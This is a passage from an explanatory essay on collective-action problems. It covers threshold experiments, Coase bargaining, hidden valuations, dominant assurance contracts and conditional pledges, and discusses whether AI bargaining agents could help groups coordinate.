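| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups. The three rows in between provide the evidence, because no group succeeded once the range widened from 10 chips to 20. In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that did not guarantee safety still had at least a 30% chance of it.

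Cooperation recovers only partly when better information arrives late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used the ten-round game with pledges and a loss of 90% of savings for missing the target. Nine of ten groups reached a known target of 120. When the target could be anything from 0 to 240, three of ten raised 120. Seven of ten raised that amount when the researchers narrowed the range to 108–132 halfway through, and four of ten when they narrowed it to 84–156. The increase from three to seven groups was not statistically significant.

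Groups can also miss a known target if it is too high. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) reports a larger experiment with groups of five, in which all 25 groups reached a known target of 100 tokens, half of their money. Only 16 of 25 reached a known target of 150, and 7 of 25 raised 150 when the target lay somewhere between 100 and 200. One likely reason more groups missed the known target of 150 than the target of 100 is that covering for a free-rider would have left the other members worse off than giving up. If one of the five pays nothing, the others need to pay 25 each to raise 100, which leaves them 15 each. To raise 150, they need to pay 37.5 each, which leaves them 2.5, less than the 4 they would have kept by giving up at the start.

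Outside the laboratory, *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) makes a related argument that climate tipping points are too uncertain and too abstract to trigger action. However, Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that even an uncertain target brings in more contributions than no target. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs instead of waiting for the science to improve. Their example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Once most countries had joined, a country that stayed out lost more from the trade restrictions than it could save by free-riding.

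### Doubt without free-riding

Doubt about the others can ruin a group even where nobody could gain from free-riding. The classic demonstration comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, which Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes in detail. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned

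$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chose 7, each player earned $1.30. A player who chose 6 when everyone else chose 7 earned $1.20. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. But a player who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if someone else in the group chose 1.

In groups of 14 to 16, first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of players had fallen to the lowest effort, 1. When effort became free, 96% chose the highest, 7. When effort cost money again, 84% had dropped to 1 within five rounds, although they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7. Unlike in the threshold model, the temporary subsidy had no lasting effect, because in this game one cautious player is enough to lower the result for everyone.

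Pairs did much better. With the same payoffs, 90% of players in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend. Crawford attributes the contrast with larger groups to strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what others will choose even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs. To see why it grows with group size, suppose each of the other players chooses 7 with probability *q* and otherwise chooses 1. In a group of *n*, choosing 7 beats choosing 1 only if *q*^(*n* − 1) is more than one half. You therefore need to be more than 50% sure that your partner will choose 7 in a pair, and more than 95% sure of each other player in a group of 15.

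Larger groups do worse because one member's low effort is enough to spoil the result. In a second set of experiments, earnings depended on the group's median effort, so a few cautious players did little harm. These groups, most of them with nine members, settled at or near their starting median, good or bad, instead of falling to the lowest effort.

### How risk and group size set a tipping point

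Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, asked what happens to payers and free-riders in a large population over time. In their model, people repeatedly meet in random groups of *n*. Each either pays a share *c* of their money or pays nothing. If fewer than *m* pay, everyone in the group loses their money with probability *p*. People tend to copy those who earn more, so if *x* is the share of the population who pay, *x* rises whenever payers earn more on average than free-riders. In units of each person's starting money, the payers' advantage is

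*p* × C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) × *x*^(*m* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *m*) − *c*

Everything between *p* and *c* is Nöldeke and Peña's probability of being pivotal, and a pivotal payment removes a risk of *p*.

Payers can therefore spread even though free-riders earn more inside every group, because payers are more often in groups that succeed. But payers don't spread when they are rare, because their groups nearly always fail, or when they are common, because their groups would succeed without them. The advantage of paying is zero at two values of *x*. The lower value is a tipping point, below which paying dies out, and the upper one is a stable mixture of payers and free-riders. For groups of six that need three payers, with a cost of one tenth of each person's money, the formula gives the following.

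| Risk *p* | Tipping point | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34% pay | 46% pay |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 72% |

If the risk of loss is below about 0.29, there is no tipping point, and paying dies out no matter how many people pay at first. Higher risk makes cooperation easier to start and more widespread, while larger groups make it harder to start and less widespread. In a group of 12 that needs six payers, the risk must exceed 0.42 for paying to last. In a group of 100 that needs 50, paying dies out even if loss is certain, because a payment costs 10% of the payer's money and decides the outcome at most 8% of the time.

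Santos and Pacheco conclude that many small agreements are more promising than one that covers everybody. That works for a problem that can be divided, such as managing separate fisheries, where each group's effort protects its own members. It is harder to apply to the atmosphere, because a small group that meets its own target still suffers if the rest of the world fails. The model also keeps the risk fixed, whereas *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (2024) argues that people's perception of risk changes as policies change. A population that begins to succeed might feel safer and stop contributing.

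### From six players to six million

Some of these results do not depend on group size. The collective-risk dilemma has a good equilibrium whenever *p* is at least the target's share of the group's money, whether the group has six players or six million. But one payment among millions almost never decides whether the group reaches its target, whereas six people who see each other's payments after every round can adjust their own towards the 120 they need. If one of them pays nothing, the other five can still reach 120 by paying 24 each.

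Other conditions become much stricter as the group grows. Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line hardly moves, because it depends on one person's costs and losses. In a group of ten with a target of 150 chips, the players can tolerate a range of about 15 chips, a tenth of the target. In a group of 1,000 with the same burden per head, the target is 15,000 chips, but the tolerable range is still about 15, a thousandth of the target. In the effort game, a member of a group of a million would choose 7 only if the chance of any given person choosing a lower number were below one in a million.

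The experiments therefore apply most directly to negotiations among a few large parties, such as governments or firms. Millions of people would face the same obstacles, but the experiments' success rates can't be used to estimate how often such a population would succeed. All the groups described here were small and anonymous, played for modest sums and had no institutions beyond a pledge. Large populations usually act through unions, parties and states, which reduce the number of negotiators but must get their own members to do what was agreed.

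The obstacles call for different kinds of help from a coordinator.

| Obstacle | What a coordinator would have to supply |
|---|---|
| Members would pay if they were sure of the others | Assurance that enough others will pay, given to everyone at once, or refunds if too few do |
| Rich and poor disagree about fair shares | A division of the cost that both accept, and visible early payments by those who can afford them |
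| One member breaks a promise near the end | Pledges that bind, or a reserve to cover the shortfall |
| Nobody knows the target precisely | A much narrower estimate, or rewards and penalties that make each contribution worth its cost |
| Members underestimate the risk | Credible information about the likely loss |
| The target takes most of what members have | Outside money, or a cheaper way to reach it |
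| The group is too large for one contribution to matter | Smaller groups with their own targets where the problem can be divided, and enforcement where it cannot |

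## Would cheaper communication and bargaining be enough?

If a group would gain from acting together, its members should in principle be able to strike a deal. Those who gain most could pay those who would otherwise refuse, leaving everyone better off. Thousands of people rarely manage this, partly because finding each other, negotiating and checking compliance would cost more than the deal is worth. The most ambitious proposal for artificial agents is to remove that cost by giving each person an agent that knows their wishes and bargains with everyone else's agents.

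### Coase's argument

The proposal goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost*, in which Ronald Coase (1960) imagined a cattle-raiser and a crop farmer on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The more steers the cattle-raiser keeps, the more crops they destroy.

| Steers in the herd | Total crop loss | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
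| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage. A third steer adds $3 to his bill, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him. Now suppose he is not liable. The farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep two steers instead of three. Keeping the third steer means turning that money down, so he again keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him. Liability changes who pays whom, but the herd is the same size either way.

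Sometimes the best deal is to stop farming. If a field yields a $12 crop and costs $10 to cultivate, the farmer makes $2. If cattle eat $3 worth of the crop and their owner has to pay for the damage, the owner would rather pay the farmer up to $3 to leave the field empty, and the farmer would accept anything above $2.

Economists call the general claim the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes it as one of the most influential and controversial ideas in economics since the Second World War. In the modern version given by Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, one that leaves no possible gain unclaimed, if property rights are clear and enforced, the parties have complete information, and negotiating is free.

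Coase called the assumption that transactions are costless "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. He wrote that direct government regulation is an alternative when factory smoke affects a vast number of people. Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that his examples each involved two parties and a harm, so free-riding never came up.

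### Agents that bargain for everyone

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), argues that AI agents could eliminate most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a "clean air fee", and the truck either pays or goes another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the other agents drop their prices to clear the road. In another example, a factory wants to emit more pollution, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a single price for accepting it. Krier writes that they "solve the collective action problem instantly".

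Economists who study markets are more cautious. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating, contracting, learning what people want and enforcing agreements. But they expect congestion and obscured prices too, and they consider the net effect on welfare an open empirical question. A reader's comment under Krier's essay gives an example of congestion: AI has made it trivial to send out customised CVs, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. Employers used to be able to infer something about how much an applicant wanted the job from the effort of applying.

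*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) focuses less on private deals than on markets designed for a purpose. It proposes "mission economies", which would direct large amounts of computing power and many agents towards a shared goal. It also suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time or data. The auction would be fair if nobody preferred another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets might not be enough, though, because more capable agents may bid more cleverly, and preliminary studies suggest that they already negotiate better deals for their users.

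Unlike Krier's coalition, a mission economy pays agents to work on the shared goal, so it changes the payoffs as well as making communication easier. Somebody still has to provide the rewards, and if the goal benefits everyone, each possible funder has a reason to leave that to others.

Krier's coalition also faces a difficulty that Coase's two neighbours did not. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must raise money to buy it off, and each will breathe the cleaner air whether or not they contribute. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory needs their consent, and each can hold out for more money. The initial legal right therefore determines how individual residents can exploit the group, as well as who pays, and faster negotiation does not stop them.

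### Staying away from the bargain

Dixit and Olson (working paper 1997, final version 2000) object in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that people first decide whether to take part in voluntary bargaining, and only those who take part then bargain with each other. Even if the bargaining is free and works perfectly, people may do better by staying out.

Suppose a footbridge costs $250 and is worth $100 to each of ten households, and nobody can keep non-payers off it. If all ten households come to a meeting about it, they build the bridge, and each pays $25 and ends up $75 ahead. But a household that stays at home ends up $100 ahead, because the other nine will build the bridge anyway. Staying at home remains the better choice until only three households attend. Those three will still build the bridge, because it is worth $300 to them in total, and each will pay $83.33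 and gain $16.67. If one of them stayed at home, the other two would not build it, because it is worth only $200 to them, so all three have a reason to attend.

The meeting therefore resembles a threshold game with a target of three. A meeting of exactly three is an equilibrium, but so is an empty one, and nothing picks out the three. If the households have no way to arrange who comes, and each attends with the same probability, that probability has to make attending exactly as good as staying at home. Attending brings $16.67 if exactly two others come, and costs a share of the bill if three or more others come, so

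16.67 × P(2 others) = 62.50 × P(3 others) + 50 × P(4 others) + …

and so on up to nine others. The solution is that each household attends with a probability of about 9%. The chance that at least three turn up and build the bridge is then below 6%, and the average household gains about $4 instead of $75. With four households, the chance of a bridge would be 23%. In a very large group it would be about 3%, even though the bridge costs no more and benefits far more people.

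Dixit and Olson's model has outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but they find that even very small transaction costs are enough to upset the efficient equilibrium. This matters for AI agents because they would make transaction costs low but not zero. Krier accepts that the agents would need computing power, privacy protection and setting up.

Coase's argument assumes that owners can keep others out, so a defender could call the footbridge an unfair test. Ellingsen and Paltseva designed an example to meet this objection. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, they gain 8 each. If family A instead refuses to join and waits to buy access later, for half of what access is worth to it, family B does best to buy the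 poor cable. B then gains 5, while A gains 10 instead of 8, even though B could have shut it out. If both refuse, neither gains anything. The economists had in mind a real island near Stockholm, where one of them used to rent a summer house. The owner of the other house wanted electricity, but the landlord did not want to help pay for it.

The loss in this example is small (a total of 15 instead of 16) unless both families refuse. It also depends on how the talks work. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen later modelled contract negotiations in more detail. They found that, in the equilibria they consider consistent, two parties always reach an efficient outcome. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, however, there are still situations in which every such equilibrium is inefficient.

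In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's two-stage game in the laboratory. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly when they had more members. Letting players talk beforehand did little to help them reach the efficient outcome, which casts doubt on the idea that groups mainly lack easy communication. Compulsory participation appears to work better. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm report that groups often came close to the best possible outcome when everyone had to join negotiations over a lowest common denominator.

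### Hiding what a shared good is worth

Even if everyone joins the bargaining, they may not be honest. Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser both knew what the crops were worth. In a large group, only you know how much you would gain from a flood barrier or a quieter street, and you may pay less if you understate it.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everybody's agreement. They proved that the probability of reaching an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the group grows, if each person's valuation is private and independent of the others'. They also gave an example in which everyone knows that "yes" is efficient and the group still fails to reach it.

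For example, a town might consider a flood barrier that costs $60 per household. Each household is equally likely to value it at $20 or $120, an average of $70, so a large town should almost always build it. No household will accept a scheme that leaves it worse off on average, and the town can learn how much households value the barrier only by asking them.

Let *h* be the probability that the town builds the barrier if a particular household reports the high value, and *l* the probability if it reports the low one. A low-value household will pay at most 20*l* on average. A high-value household could claim to be a low-value one, which would leave it 100*l* ahead, so the scheme must leave it at least that much for telling the truth. It will therefore pay at most 120*h* − 100*l*. As half the households are of each kind, the most the town can collect per household is

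60*h* − 40*l*

and the average cost per household is

30*h* + 30*l*

The money covers the cost only if *l* is at most three sevenths of *h*, which means that a single household reporting the low value must reduce the chance that the barrier is built by at least 57%. Two neighbours can agree on such a rule. In a town of 100 households, one report can have that much influence only if the town requires about 70 households to report the high value before it builds. The town will almost never find that many, although 40 would be enough to justify the cost.

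| Households | Chance that the barrier is worth its cost | Best chance of building it under any voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 10 | 83% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | less than 0.01% |

The table assumes that bargaining is free. The last column is still so low because each household has less reason to be honest as the group grows. Lehrer and Neeman (2000) explain in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* that people who gain from a change understate their gains and people who lose from it exaggerate their losses. Only the fear of preventing a deal they want restrains them, and in a large group one person's answer is very unlikely to prevent it.

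Lehrer and Neeman extend the result to people whose wishes resemble their neighbours', provided the rules treat everyone alike. As the group grows, bargaining either changes almost nothing or forces something on at least some members. Lehrer and Neeman suggest that this helps explain why American oil producers were so slow to manage shared oil fields jointly. The industry began in 1859, and producers generally agreed that joint management was more efficient, yet in 1975 as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully under joint management.

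### What agents could change

Agents would help most if they could make people's valuations verifiable. An agent that had followed a household's spending and insurance for years might estimate what a flood barrier was worth to it, and if the town could rely on that estimate, the household could no longer understate its valuation. But Krier wants each agent to be a "tireless, personal advocate" whose user has complete privacy and control over the profile it builds. A loyal advocate would report $20 for a household that valued the barrier at $120. Krier suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the underlying data. These could show that an agent had calculated its bid from a given profile, but not that the profile was accurate. To get honest valuations, the town would need agents that served its interests as well as their users'.

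Agents might also exploit what people know about each other. Economists have designed schemes that get people to tell the truth by paying them according to how their reports fit with those of others. Lehrer and Neeman set these schemes aside for large groups, partly because the organiser would have to keep track of everyone's position relative to everyone else, which they considered impractical. Software makes this record-keeping much easier, but it does less about their other objection, that whoever runs the scheme is unlikely to know what one particular person believes about another.

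Committing early is more promising. Before a household knows whether it is in a high-value or a low-value position, it can expect to gain about $10 from a barrier that costs it $60, so it has good reason to agree in advance to pay its share if the town decides to build. Few people would read such agreements for every issue that might come up, but their agents could. However, people can also decline to sign, so the footbridge problem returns unless the agreement takes effect only once enough others have signed, as a conditional pledge does. Agents can also make refusal easier. In the cable example, family A gains by making its refusal irrevocable, which it could easily do by instructing its agent to ignore every offer until the cable was in place.

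Compulsory participation removes both obstacles. Suppose the town can charge every household $60, and builds the barrier if at least 40% of them say it is worth more than that. A household's answer no longer affects its share of the bill, so it has no reason to lie, and the town builds the barrier exactly when it should. But when the barrier is built, every low-value household loses $40. Software can't settle whether a town may impose that loss, because that depends on who has the authority to do it and whether people accept it.

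To stop homeowners from demanding absurd sums before they agree to a new building, Krier suggests that they form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into one offer. He argues that members would then do best to be honest, because everyone receives the same price and exaggerating only risks the deal. But if every member has to agree, the price must be at least as high as the highest figure entered, so the person who enters that figure can still push the price up. Krier adds stronger measures for people who habitually exaggerate. Their votes would lose weight, or they would pay a regular tax on the value they claimed. A coalition that vetoed a project would also have to compensate those who lost by the veto. These rules might well work, but they would do so by penalizing refusal, which is a form of coercion. Dixit and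 Olson also end up proposing a kind of coercion to restore efficiency.

Krier would still have the state enforce contracts, decide through democratic politics who starts with which rights, and prevent catastrophes such as the deliberate release of a pathogen, since someone planning one is not trying to bargain. He also notes that a poor farmer who needs cash might sell the right to pollute at a low price, and he suggests public funding for basic agents and equal votes on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood.

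### Agreeing on a statement

AI agents could also help groups earlier, by working out what their members can agree on. Forethought, a research organisation, expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to handle disagreements. The best-known experimental evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

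The system works with small groups of people who disagree about a social or political question. Each member writes an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects the statement with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

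The studies involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Members' views also moved closer together during the discussion. Successful statements gave room to dissenting views as well as the majority's opinion. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

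This is good evidence that, at least in small groups, software can do the first two jobs of a coordinator, which are learning what people want and carrying messages between them. That may be enough for some groups, as it was for most of the blue and green societies that held a poll.

The Habermas Machine's participants, though, did not have to pay for or carry out what they had agreed. Barrett and Dannenberg's students did have to pay, and when the target was vague, most of them bought less than they had pledged. In the town with the flood barrier, all 100 households could sincerely endorse a statement that the barrier is needed and that those who benefit most should pay most. But a household that values the barrier at $120 would still save money by reporting a value of $20 when it was time to pay.

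## Can software make pledges that bind only if enough others join?

In an assurance contract, people pledge towards a target and nobody pays unless the pledges reach it. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use this rule, which software handles easily because it only has to add up the pledges and charge everyone or no one. Such a contract should reassure people who like a plan but fear paying for it in vain, though it does less to persuade people who would rather let others pay.

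The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates these two motives with the example of a town on a flooding plain. A dike six feet high will hold back the river, and a lower one will do nothing. Each resident faces these payoffs:

| | Others don't help | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | −100 | 900 |
| Stays home | 0 | 950 |

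Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall to finish the dike. The −100 becomes 0, because nobody will work on a dike that would fail. That could save a town whose residents would never knowingly free-ride but doubt each other. The announcement doesn't change the right-hand column, where a selfish resident still prefers 950 to 900. The refund in Palfrey and Rosenthal's threshold game has the same limit.

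The mayor could instead make the pledge bind only if every resident signs. Nobody could then free-ride or lose by signing. But Tabarrok points out that nobody signing would still be an equilibrium. If signing requires even a walk to the town hall, anyone who expects one neighbour to stay home will stay home too.

### A bonus when the drive fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the drive fails. Take 100 households and a dike worth $100 to each. Pledging means paying $80 if the drive succeeds and receiving $5 if it fails. (Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) uses the same $100 and $80.)

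If the dike costs $8,000, the organiser needs all 100 pledges.

| What the other 99 do | Gain from pledging | Gain from not pledging |
|---|---|---|
| At least one refuses | $5 | $0 |
| All pledge | $20 | $0 |

Pledging is better in both rows, so a household should pledge no matter what it expects the others to do. If every household sees this, the drive succeeds and the organiser never pays a bonus.

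But this version is fragile. If each household has a 1% chance of overlooking the message, all 100 will pledge only 37% of the time. Households must also believe the organiser when he says there will be no second attempt. If 99 households pledge and one refuses, the 99 could still build the dike for $80.81 each and be better off. A household that expects them to build it anyway has a reason to refuse, just as Dixit and Olson's households had a reason to skip the meeting. Even if software automatically cancels a failed drive, people can start another.

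Now suppose the dike costs $4,800, so 60 pledges are enough.

| How many others pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from not pledging |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | $5 | $0 |
| Exactly 59 | $20 | $0 |
| 60 or more | $20 | $100 |

The bonus still rules out the outcome in which nobody pledges, since a lone pledger would collect $5. Any arrangement in which exactly 60 households pledge is stable, but the households may have no way to settle which 60. If they cannot, and each pledges with the same probability, the equilibrium chance of success is about 8% with the $5 bonus, about 23% with a $20 bonus, and less than one in a trillion with no bonus. Even with the $5 bonus, the organiser would lose more than $200 per attempt on average.

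One way out is to offer the contract to only 60 households and require all of them to sign. Pledging is then the best choice again for each of the 60, while the other 40 get the dike free. Another way is to exclude non-payers, which is possible with a toll bridge but not with a dike. Tabarrok shows that when non-payers are excluded, pledging is best for everyone, however many pledges the project needs.

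Choosing the 60 is hard if the organiser doesn't know who values the dike at more than $80. Suppose households' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. By Tabarrok's formulas, the most an organiser can expect to collect from 100 households, after paying bonuses, is about $200, although the dike is worth about $5,000 to them in total. From 10,000 households, the organiser can expect about $2,000, although the total value is $500,000. Revenue grows only with the square root of the number of people because it depends on how often a single pledge decides the outcome. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds the same square-root growth and expresses doubt that the contracts can raise much money under most realistic conditions. Mailath and Postlewaite's result about bargaining also suggests that it is hard to charge a large group whose members' valuations are private.

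### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Refund bonuses help small groups fund projects a good deal more often. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students at Purdue University into groups of ten and gave them two minutes to fund a project costing 300 experimental dollars. Each student privately learned how much the project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100. Students saw pledges as they came in and could not withdraw their own. Every project was worth funding, since even the least valuable was worth 469 to its group. In some drives, students who had pledged to a failed project got their money back plus 20%. In others, only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus.

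| | Projects funded | Average shortfall in failed drives |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| Refund plus 20% bonus | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| Refund plus 20% bonus on early pledges only | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

Without a bonus, drives that started slowly usually stayed slow, and 22% of students in failed drives pledged nothing, compared with about 8% with either bonus. The difference between the two bonuses could be due to chance, but the one for early pledges cost the organiser less. When the bonus was available until the end, students tended to wait and then rush to pledge at the last second, and sometimes the pledges fell short. In all three versions, drives succeeded less often with practice, as students learned to hold back. Software agents could time a last-second pledge much more precisely than students, so an early bonus deadline would matter even more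 for them.

A newer experiment by the same three economists studies holdouts, owners who refuse to sell when a developer needs several adjoining plots. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a bonus for owners who agreed to a sale that then fell through raised the number of sales by 35% in the second half of the sessions. Groups reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often. Bonuses may also help backers judge a project. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it.

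The crowdfunding groups had only ten members. Cason and colleagues cite research suggesting that groups of ten can have as much trouble funding a public good as groups of 40 or 100, but that research did not test bonuses. The calculation for 100 households suggests that a small bonus would help much less in a group that large, at least if nobody can choose who pledges.

### Letting each person set the condition

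A crowdfunding site sets one target for everybody, whereas the conditional contribution mechanism lets each person choose a condition, such as "I will contribute if at least three others do". *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) presents a version in which each person either contributes or does not. To find the largest group whose conditions can all be met, a computer looks for the largest *k* such that at least *k* people require no more than *k* − 1 others. Those people then contribute. If three people in a group of five ask for two others, one asks for four and one refuses outright, the first three contribute.

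Granovetter's second crowd stopped at one rioter because nobody would go second. Under this rule, if the same 100 people were planning a strike and filed their thresholds as conditional pledges, the computer would find that all 100 conditions hold when all 100 take part. Because it starts by assuming that everyone takes part, it reaches the resting point with the most participants without needing a committed minority to push the group past the tipping point. It could also keep the pledges sealed until enough of them matched, so an employer would not learn who had pledged to join a strike that failed to gather support.

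People who would rather let others act may not state their true thresholds, though. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested the rule in a game where that temptation is strong. He had 195 people play 20 rounds in groups of five. In each round, a member could keep 10 points or give them up so that every member, including the giver, received 6. In this even-returns game, ordinary giving always leaves the giver 4 points worse off. The percentages below are average contribution rates over the last ten rounds.

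| | Ordinary giving | Conditional pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, and everyone knows it | 60% | 93% |
| Each member has a 20% chance of not benefiting, and only that member knows | 53%* | 81%* |

*Among members who benefit.

Conditional pledges work here because they change the payoffs, making each member's contribution decisive when it otherwise would not be. Suppose all five members pledge to give "only if all four others do". Each ends the round with 30 points. A member who switches to "never" would have 34 if the other four still gave, but their conditions fail, so he ends up with 10.

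One member can still free-ride. If four members each pledge on condition that three others join, and the fifth refuses, the four get 24 points each and the fifth gets 34. None of the four gains by leaving, because the arrangement would then collapse. In the first section's group of ten, where each $10 gift brings everyone $3, up to three members could hold out in this way. Economists call such outcomes efficient because nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, but the people who pay may not consider them fair.

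The results also depend on repetition. When the game is played once, it has many equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes. Over several rounds, members can test better offers without risk. If three of five members are contributing, each of the other two can offer to contribute only if all four others do, and as soon as both make that offer, all five contribute. When everyone benefited and knew it, every group had at least four contributors in each of the last four rounds. When some members secretly did not benefit, contributions collapsed near the end in some groups, partly because members who tried to free-ride caused the arrangement to fail for everyone.

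Later versions let members pledge amounts as well as a plain yes or no. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) tested pledges such as "I will give *x* if the total reaches *y*" in the laboratory and found that almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when members knew each other's situations. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the idea to several kinds of contribution at once, such as emission cuts and payments into a climate fund. Each party makes two conditional offers, one to keep the present arrangement and one to propose a better one. The paper proves that parties who never risk ending up worse off than they are now will eventually reach an efficient outcome, though it may take a long time.

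Oechssler reports that the mechanism has worked in groups of up to 15. He also helped organise a fundraiser for Ukraine that raised more than €60,000 with a variant called "Your contribution squared". Donors promised to give €*X* if at least *X* people promised at least that much, so 100 people at €100 each would raise €10,000. The fundraiser had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much an ordinary appeal would have raised.

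### An agreement between states

American states have been making conditional pledges for two decades. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, a state passes a law to give its electoral votes to the presidential candidate with the most votes nationwide. Under the text published in Vermont Statutes Online as *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* (2011), the compact takes effect only when its members hold a majority of electoral votes, or 270. Until then, a state can join without changing how it awards its electoral votes. A state that switched alone might give its votes to a candidate its own voters had rejected, and the country would still elect presidents in the old way.

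Greene's *Democrats Now Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College. Here's How* (2026) reports that 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, had joined the compact by November 2026. Virginia had joined in April. The compact's campaign organisation, National Popular Vote (2026), hopes to gain in 2027 the 48 votes still needed to reach 270, from among five states where Democrats won full control in the midterm elections. These are Pennsylvania (19 votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). If no other state joins, the compact needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and at least two of the other three. Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Arizona and Nevada would bring the total to only 268, although Associated Press' *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026) suggests that Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and any two of the remaining three would be enough.

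The governors of Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have spoken in favour, while Arizona's would not take a position. Nevada's governor vetoed the compact in 2019 because he thought it would reduce the influence of small states. All the members are Democratic-led, so much of the delay probably comes from disagreement about the goal, which a conditional pledge cannot resolve. But one advantage of the compact is that states that joined many years ago have lost nothing by waiting, and their electoral votes still count towards the 270.

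It is unclear whether member states would keep their pledges in a close election, and none has yet had to. A state may withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term does not take effect until the next term has begun. National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact between Election Day* argues that the Constitution also prevents a state from leaving during that period, because the compact is a contract. The states are relying on courts to enforce the agreement, and the Associated Press expects legal challenges that could reach the Supreme Court.

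### What an AI agent could add

Crowdfunding software already counts pledges. An AI agent could help more by finding people who are likely to make them. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* suggests that artificial general intelligence might make the contracts work better by predicting what people value. In the dike example, an organiser could use such predictions to approach 60 households that value the dike at more than $80 and require all of them to sign. The predictions would have to be very accurate. If each is right 90% of the time, all 60 households will value the dike that highly in only about one drive in 500. At 99% accuracy the chance is 55%, and at 99.9% it is 94%. An organiser could keep a few replacements in reserve, but households that knew about them would have less reason to sign.

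Cason and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's advice to first ask the people who will certainly give, then show their names to those who are unsure. But Franklin refused to name the generous people he knew because he thought too many requests would put them off. Software could put generous people off much sooner by sending many more appeals.

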